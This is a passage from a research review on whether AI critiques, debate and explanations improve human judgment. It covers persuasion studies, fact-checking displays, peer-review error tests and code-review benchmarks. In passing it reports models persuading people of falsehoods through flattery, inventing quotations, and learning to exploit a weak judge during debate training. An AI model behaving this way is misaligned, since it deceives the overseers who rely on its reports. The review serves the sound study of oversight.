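Conversation persuaded people 42% of the time overall, compared with 17% for the hint, so the models were not relying only on people's deference to AI. Feedback made people much warier of a bad adviser. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (48% compared with 38%, a difference that could be chance).

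People had some ability to recognise a bad argument. On the first four questions, without feedback, the adviser won them over 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints were no more persuasive when they were right, so something in the conversation seems to have helped people judge. But in two other experiments, where the last question was one participants were unsure about, right answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones.

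Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who received the same instructions. On the final question, the human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. GPT-5's smaller drop in persuasiveness would be worrying if it held up, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

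Like the participants without feedback, people who rate critiques usually don't learn whether the reported bug was real. A developer who knows the errors could tell raters the truth after each comparison, which might make them more sceptical of a tool that has misled them. But the raters would then be learning from ground truth, so the method would work only on problems where the developer already had it.

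### Why an opponent changes the result

These results suggest that developers should avoid making models more persuasive, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found an exception. It used questions from the same reading benchmark as Wen and colleagues, but its judges could not see the story. In one condition, called consultancy, a single model that had read the story argued for one of two answers, and the judge could question it. The answer it argued for was right half the time. In the other condition, debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both formats had a total limit of 900 words.

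Human judges were right about 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were through best-of-n selection, in which a second model picked the most convincing of up to 16 versions of each argument. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This comparison used AI judges, so it does not show that people would follow the same trend. The human judges did, however, reach 88% accuracy with the most persuasive debaters.

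The difference follows partly from how the two formats work. Let r be how often a consultant convinces the judge when it is right, and w how often it does so when it is wrong. If it argues for each answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{r + (1 - w)}{2}$$

Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time. It convinces the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 50% when arguing for the wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is 65%. If training makes the consultant more persuasive and raises those rates to 95% and 85%, the judge agrees with it far more often, but accuracy falls to 55%. If the consultant always convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

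Only one side can win a debate, so accuracy depends on how much more persuasive the right side is. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to 76% accuracy. If training adds the same number of points to both sides, accuracy doesn't change. Khan and colleagues found that training added more to the side with the right answer, probably because a false argument gives a skilled opponent something to attack. A consultant can leave out the passage that refutes its answer, but an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to quote it.

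Judges could easily verify such attacks because a tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and they knew to trust only those. Without the tool, a debater could have invented a passage, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did, and the judge would have had no way to tell.

A review tool is much more like a consultant than a debater, because it argues that the work is faulty and usually nobody argues back. Training it to win raters' approval therefore risks the decline that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy. Adding a second tool may not be enough if the two never respond to each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test with AI judges on programming problems, in which two consultants each defended their own solution without seeing the other's. The second consultant made no detectable difference with a larger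 judge model and made the verdicts worse with a smaller one. An equivalent of debate for code review would need a model that reads the critique and defends the code against it.

### Later debates with human judges

The results of debate experiments vary with the setup. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which short debates failed to help people with the same reading questions. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A programmer reviewing code can usually see all of it, so the most favourable results may not carry over to code review.

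*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used disputed factual claims instead of stories. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Debate did better than consultancy for all five kinds of judge, one human and four AI.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's false beliefs. Their topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

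Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. The final scores are only nine points apart, and the percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 and 80 people, so that gap could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy did not change significantly (50.6% to 58.4%).

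Combining several human judges looked promising, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% under a weighted vote. AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer who replaces human judges with AI ones therefore cannot assume that debate will still help.

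Training on debates may also teach models to take advantage of a weak judge, which is a problem debate is meant to solve. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback did.

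## Experiments on whether assistance makes human judges more accurate

Most review tools have no opponent to point out their mistakes, so the person reading a critique has to decide whether to believe it. People may ignore a correct critique or follow a wrong one, so their accuracy with the tool can be low even when the tool is good. For example, an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors in the programming-competition test.

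Suppose a tool is right in a share q of cases. Let g_r be the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when the tool is right, and g_w the change when it is wrong. The overall effect of the tool is

$$\text{gain} = q \cdot g_r + (1 - q) \cdot g_w$$

A tool that is right 80% of the time might raise its users' accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lower it by 30 when it is wrong, for an average gain of only 2 points. Testing the tool by itself measures how often it is right (q) but not these two effects on users, and a preference rate measures none of the three.

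Assisted people should do better than people working alone, but this is easy to achieve if the tool is more accurate than they are. Someone who agrees with everything the tool reports will be exactly as accurate as the tool. If assisted people score lower than the tool, their own judgment has made the result worse.

### Ten versions of one fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They used 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote for users in late 2023 and early 2024, and took the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as the correct verdict on each. Their AI fact-checker was more accurate overall than ordinary raters, so they looked for sentences on which human judgment could still improve accuracy. They had the AI judge each sentence up to 50 times and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed.

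On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the verdicts agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted people did almost 11 percentage points better. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The main experiment tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, worked under different conditions. One group had no assistance. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts and its confidence score. The tenth group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The displays warned people that the AI could be misleading.

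| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. Evidence alone raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. With reasoning and verdicts as well, people gained almost 15 points when the AI was right but lost about 16 when it was wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Adding the confidence score did not prevent the loss. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7% overall). The group shown opposing arguments scored lowest, at 64.9%, although its difference from the unassisted group could be due to chance. That display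 had twice as much text as any other, and many people may have ignored it.

Quotations can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The AI fact-checker copied them word for word from web pages, and a rater who reads them without its verdict has to reach their own. Jain and colleagues note that they counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, so some of the evidence in those cases may have been good.

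The reasoning may also have been unusually persuasive. The researchers took the outputs that reached the AI's majority verdict and displayed the one scored highest by a reward model they had trained on side-by-side preferences. They did not test whether outputs chosen another way would have misled fewer people, so it is unclear how much this selection contributed to the over-reliance.

The advantage of the evidence display is less certain than it appears in the table. Of the nine displays, only this one significantly beat working alone (p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons there is roughly a one-in-five chance of a result that strong even if none of the displays helps. The evidence display also wasn't significantly better than the fuller display with reasoning and verdicts. It is more certain that the fuller display did harm when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

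The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the gains and losses in the table applied to all sentences, the fuller display would work better than evidence alone when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the assisted people, so there was little reason to involve people.

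### Practice and pay

The study achieved its best result in a second round with the evidence display. The researchers collected more ratings per sentence, took majority votes on the 280 difficult sentences and let the AI decide the rest. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance. However, the researchers opened this round to people who had taken part before and compared it with ratings from the first, less experienced group, so some of the two-point improvement may come from practice.

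Raters became more accurate with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool for another wave, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the difficult ones. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore get a result that no longer holds once those raters gain experience.

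Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. With this bonus, unassisted people did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), which suggests that they were trying harder. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still agreed with it when it was wrong. All the displays also made people slower, which accuracy figures don't show.

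### Other kinds of task

Jain also led a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether these results extend beyond fact-checking. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long texts and detecting deception. With one set excluded because it was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. Letting people decide when the AI seemed unsure raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably.

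People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so human judgment could add little to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers tried two kinds of assistance on questions where the AI had low confidence. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions used for the final test, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

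Xu and colleagues call this evidence of over-reliance, but people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had alone. Under the stricter definition, the assistance neither helped them catch errors nor caused new ones. When the researchers read individual responses, they saw signs that people deferred too much to the AI. People fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct, and on tedious questions they used the AI's answer as a shortcut.

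The second kind of assistance split each question into smaller ones and gave people those the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It didn't help people detect deception, because the AI split up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, it produced questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. A code reviewer that divides a program into small checks could similarly leave out the most important question. The results for each subject are based on few questions, and the participants were members of the public working with a single model.

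Results have been better in some specialised work. The 2026 study *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* concerns court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone. They followed some incorrect recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They gained more by accepting correct recommendations than they lost by following incorrect ones.

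*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI assistants for people reporting illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. A conventional assistant explained its recommendation, while an "evaluative" one was meant to help people weigh the possibilities. When the AI was right, users chose the correct legal provision 86.7% of the time with the conventional assistant and 82.0% with the evaluative one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wrong advice lowered accuracy substantially in both groups, but less in the evaluative one.

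Nearly correct answers did the most damage, presumably because they are hard to reject. Even when judges' decisions improved, their written justifications did not reliably improve, which is a problem for reviewers who have to explain to an author what is wrong.

### When people expect the AI to be right

Raters usually know that a modern AI system is right most of the time, and this may make its mistakes harder to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* (2025), using difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told people that the AI was usually but not always correct, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

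In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions, asked GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. People were right about 55% of the time at first. Afterwards they were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them. Both groups would have done better, at 75%, if they had accepted the AI's original answers without any conversation.

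The opposing arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped people on questions the AI had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. In another 20, GPT-3.5 had simply supported the correct answer in the conversation. Some apparent successes of human oversight were therefore due to changes in the model's answer. Looking for contradictions would also fail against a model that was wrong but consistent.

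Participants in the second experiment had much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and paid them at least $840 each. Everyone read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Ten other people who did the same research without any AI help also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison of averages, but these two show that a non-expert could answer most of the questions through research.

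Checking GPT-4's wrong answers online left people more confident in them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms three true details in an argument may come to trust its false conclusion. Alternatively, the online sources may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and would have misled people who had never seen its answer. Separating these explanations would take a much larger group without AI help.

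The list of questions was a fairly weak form of assistance. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would send a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer.

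These null results conflict with a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of their study. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6).

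The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the chatbot alone, but it cannot catch the chatbot's errors on subjects the person knows nothing about. It also becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. The transcripts cannot prove that participants did this, since harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

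Evidence from other studies is mixed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people with AI help did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The subset of experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. People with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and to do better than either alone when people were better. Recchia and colleagues warn that their own null results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

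### Whether people can tell what helps them

If people could tell which assistance made them more accurate, developers could ask for their preferences and skip these expensive trials. Several of the trials cannot test whether people can tell. Jain and colleagues asked raters whether each fact-check was "not at all", "somewhat" or "extremely" helpful, but did not report the answers. Xu and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues recorded people's confidence in their own answers, which is different from their opinion of the assistance.

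A rating may also reflect how clear an explanation is, whether or not it improves decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and says it has utility if it helps them reach a goal such as a more accurate decision.

The gap between what people prefer and what helps them is older than current language models. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes early studies in which computer users preferred interfaces that made them slower. It also cites research in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because the active classes took more effort.

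Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that people could prefer and trust one AI decision-support interface even though they performed worse with it than with another. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues studied designs that force people to think, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. These designs can reduce over-reliance, but the researchers found a trade-off between people's performance and their ratings of the system. A developer who chose designs by their ratings might therefore remove a feature that prevents mistakes.

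*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
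|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence by only a fifth of a point and did not improve their accuracy. It also did not help them catch the AI's mistakes, and when the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

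The same researchers found the opposite with verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave all of them answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing questions so that exactly 60% of those answers were right. One group saw only the answers, one also saw an AI-written explanation, one also saw an expert's explanation, and one also saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option.

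| What people saw with the answer | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected | Accuracy | Clarity (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – | – |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.74 | 4.00 |

The AI explanation had the highest ratings and also produced the most accurate decisions, well above the 60% that students would have scored by always agreeing with the AI, so choosing by preference would have worked here. The ratings were less reliable for ranking the other kinds of assistance. People trusted the probabilities slightly more than the expert explanation but were less accurate with them, though those differences are small and each group had only 20 people.

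Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal arguments are easier to explain in words than visual patterns are. If so, written critiques may suit essays and legal documents better than charts or page layouts. But the experiments also used different models and explanations, so the type of task may not account for the difference in results. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

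Fact-checking is a closer comparison to review tools because people can look at the evidence behind a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. For each claim, they could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the confidence score.

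| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Appropriate choices overall | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The row for appropriate choices averages the rate at which people used right verdicts and the rate at which they declined wrong ones. The three groups are within about a point of each other on this measure. Both groups with explanations rated them about half a point more helpful than the third group rated its repeated verdict, so a developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have expected the explanations to improve people's choices, which did not happen.

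The higher ratings may still reflect a real benefit. People with explanations opened fewer documents and chose about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. People also rated explanations as more useful when the AI was right (an average of 5.30 out of 7) than when it was wrong (4.56). This suggests they could partly tell good advice from bad within one system, even though the higher-rated system did not lead to better choices.

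What raters are asked also matters. Schuff and colleagues had 200 people predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how often they predicted it correctly. When the program was made more random, people predicted it less accurately but did not feel it was less predictable. Still, people who felt more able to predict the program tended to predict it better, while those who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. A developer who has to rely on ratings may therefore learn more by asking people whether they can tell what a tool will get wrong than whether they trust it.

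## Tests with known errors, and how they compare with usefulness ratings

People often cannot tell which assistant helps them, so developers also need scores that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a review. Medical journals had the same problem with human referees, and in the 1990s researchers began sending referees papers with planted errors. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Hiding the authors' names or making referees sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses the referees found.

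In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent referees an invented manuscript about a migraine drug, with ten major errors. The referees found about a third of them, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

A larger trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 referees three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the major errors. The number found also varied a lot between referees. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that nearly a quarter of referees found one error or none.

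These rates may understate how well referees can find errors. A referee who has found two fatal flaws already has reason to reject the paper and may stop looking for the other seven. The catch rate on a paper full of errors is a poor guide to how often the same referee would catch a single error in an otherwise sound paper.

### Editors' ratings and the flaws referees found

Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared ratings of human referees with the errors they caught. Over three and a half years, a journal's editors graded 4,161 reviews by 395 referees on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers also had 124 of the referees review a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. A referee's average grade correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated referees reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

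To see what a correlation of 0.53 means for choosing between two reviewers, suppose that grades and flaws found both follow a bell curve. The chance that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen referees also finds more flaws is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.53)}{\pi} \approx 0.68$$

An editor who chose the assistant with the higher usefulness rating would pick the better error-finder about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. The ratings are useful, but the editor would still choose wrongly fairly often.

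These editors had advantages that most people who rate AI critiques lack. Each manuscript had about four reviews, so an editor could often see what one referee had found and another had missed. Each referee's grade also averaged about ten reviews. Callaham and colleagues attribute only about 20% of the variation in individual grades to the referee, so a single grade would have predicted much less. But one manuscript is a noisy test of a referee's ability, and a longer test might have shown a stronger correlation.

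Simpler signs of quality worked less well. Callaham and colleagues found that neither how often a referee recommended acceptance nor how often the referee agreed with the editor's final decision was a good guide to how many flaws the referee would find.

The BMJ trial provides a second comparison, because it also tested whether training improves referees. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned referees to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Two editors then rated each review on an eight-item scale, while two other researchers counted the planted major errors it identified. These are the results for the first paper reviewed after training.

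| | Major errors found (of 9) | Quality rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.56 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 2.72 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 2.85 |

The workshop raised the number of errors found by 39% but the quality rating by only 0.16 points. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor. An editor who saw only the ratings would have concluded that neither kind of training helped much.

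The two measures disagree less if the gains are compared with the normal variation between referees. On that basis, the self-taught package improved error-finding by about half a standard deviation and the rating by about 0.4. The workshop improved error-finding by about 0.4 and the rating by about 0.2, roughly half as much. Neither measure showed a clear benefit six months later.

Counting errors was also more reliable than rating quality. Schroter and colleagues report agreement of 0.91 between the two people counting errors and 0.65 between the two editors rating quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar difference among the people who rated CriticGPT's critiques. Yet journals have seldom counted errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 survey of 22 randomised trials, found only two that used manuscripts with added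 errors.

### How researchers make answer keys for AI reviewers

Planting errors also works for AI reviewers, as in the tests of CriticGPT and in Litvak's psychology papers. The main alternative for code is to start from a bug that programmers discovered and fixed, then work backwards to the change that introduced it. The standard tool "git blame" shows which earlier change last modified each line that the fix replaced. The researcher gives that change to the review tool and tests whether the tool reports the bug.

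*CR-Bench* includes a bug from Django, a framework for building websites. One function removes punctuation from the end of a web address before turning it into a link. Some symbols have longer codes in web pages, such as "&lt;" for "<". The function measured the short version of the text but cut the long version at that position, which left stray letters outside the link. A reviewer who saw the original change could have noticed that the two versions differ in length.

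Tracing bugs this way is error-prone, because the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had an AI model check 1,168 traced bugs and kept 736. They discarded others whose descriptions were too vague to score against.

Researchers can also collect bugs that human reviewers pointed out and the code's author fixed before the change was merged into the main code. Yang and colleagues began with 1.4 million discussion threads from open-source projects. They removed comments from bots, comments that the code's author had rejected and remarks about style. They obtained 865 bugs from a sample of 8,639 of the remaining threads.

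SWR-Bench, a 2025 test with 1,000 code-review tasks, uses a broader standard. It scores tools against changes that people have verified. *CR-Bench-v2* criticises this standard because such changes can be matters of taste. A tool that ignores a requested style change would lose credit even if it found every bug.

Identifying errors in work other than code usually requires experts. FindTheFlaws (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked the specific errors in its reasoning. Researchers can use the correct solutions to count a critic's false alarms, and the marked errors to check whether it rejected a flawed solution for the right reason.

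### Detection and usefulness in CR-Bench-v2

*CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026, scores the same review comments for both caught errors and usefulness. Its bugs come from SWE-Bench, a public collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. The researchers kept faults that an AI model thought a careful reviewer could have prevented and that they could trace to a single pull request. They tested nine review systems on 174 of these and calculated the share of known bugs that each one caught:

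$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} d_i$$

B is the number of pull requests, each with one known bug, and d is 1 if at least one comment identifies that bug and 0 otherwise. The usefulness rate is still the share of comments that identify the known bug or make another valid suggestion.

Eight of the nine systems came from testing four AI models in two ways. In one, the model reviewed the change in a single pass. In the other, it also looked for bugs it had missed and revised its review. The ninth system was Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer.

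| System | Detection rate | Usefulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revised | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2, revised | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, revised | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, revised | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |

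Usefulness ratings and bug detection rates have a correlation of about 0.87 across the eight systems that the researchers built, because stronger models tend to do better on both. But the top two systems detect bugs almost equally often and differ by 17 points in usefulness. Including Gemini Code Assist lowers the correlation to about 0.67, because it ranks third in usefulness but found only about 14 of the 174 known bugs. A developer who chose by usefulness would prefer it to the revised GPT-5-mini system, which found about 59.

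The scores can differ this much because very few comments concern the known bug. The revised GPT-5.2 system wrote about 1,600 comments and caught about 57 known bugs. If each of those bugs accounts for one comment, those comments make up less than 4% of the total. If the system missed all 57 bugs, its usefulness rate would still be about 86%. The usefulness rate also doesn't penalise a tool for making few comments, so one that makes a few safe remarks on each change can score well.

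The detection rate of one third covers both serious and minor bugs. The two revised GPT systems caught 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

### Who decides that a comment is useful

The usefulness rates in *CR-Bench-v2* are a proxy for human preference, because three AI judges labeled the comments. Each judge sorted the same comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, and the scores above are averages across the judges. The judges disagreed widely about how many comments were useful.

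| Judge | GPT-5.2, revised | GPT-5-mini, revised | Gemini Code Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.4% | 41.7% | 58.1% |

The 17-point gap between the two GPT systems becomes 2, 11 or 39 points when measured by a single judge. Gemini Code Assist's clear lead over GPT-5-mini comes almost entirely from DeepSeek's scores, since the other two judges scored those systems within a point of each other. The three judges' results were much closer on whether Gemini Code Assist had found the known bugs, with detection rates between 7.5% and 8.6%.

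The wording of the instructions matters as much as the choice of judge. The standard instructions tell judges to label a comment as noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful. The researchers also tried strict and lenient versions on comments from the single-pass GPT-5.2 system. Across all combinations of judge and instructions, the usefulness rate for the same comments ranged from 15.4% to 99.1%, while the detection rate ranged from 21.8% to 31.0%. The version meant to be lenient often produced lower usefulness rates than the strict one.

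Three experts, two software engineers and a technical director, labeled 60 comments from the revised GPT-5.2 system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three judges, matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of them. The experts agreed with one another about as often, with pairs matching on 48% to 75% of comments. Claude was most reliable on bug hits, and many of its mistakes were bug hits it labeled as suggestions. Nobody checked the other two judges against people.

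One of the 60 comments shows why usefulness is hard to judge. It warned that some new code would crash on versions of Python older than 2.7. The comment was labelled noise, but it might have been valuable to a project that still supported those versions. A programmer on that project could judge whether it was useful more easily than an outside expert or an AI judge.

Conclusions about usefulness also changed between the two versions of the benchmark. In *CR-Bench*, from March 2026, asking GPT-5.2 to revise its review lowered the usefulness rate from 83.6% to 66.1%, and the researchers described a trade-off between finding bugs and producing noise. In *CR-Bench-v2*, revision raised the rate from 81.7% to 89.5%, according to the same judge's labels. Detection rose almost identically in the two studies, from 27.0% to 32.8% in the first and from 26.4% to 32.2% in the second. The researchers do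 not explain the reversal in usefulness, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences in that measure.

### Higher scores on CRBugBench

Yang and colleagues reported much higher scores on CRBugBench, a benchmark they published in October 2026. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages. People found half of the bugs before merging and the other half later. The agent gets a copy of the whole project as it stood at the time and can search it and run code. It is not told whether the change contains a bug, and it ranks its findings by severity.

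In its first five findings, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs found before merging are probably easier, because a reviewer had already noticed each one. The 64.2% is more relevant to what an assistant can add, because these bugs reached the main code despite any earlier review.

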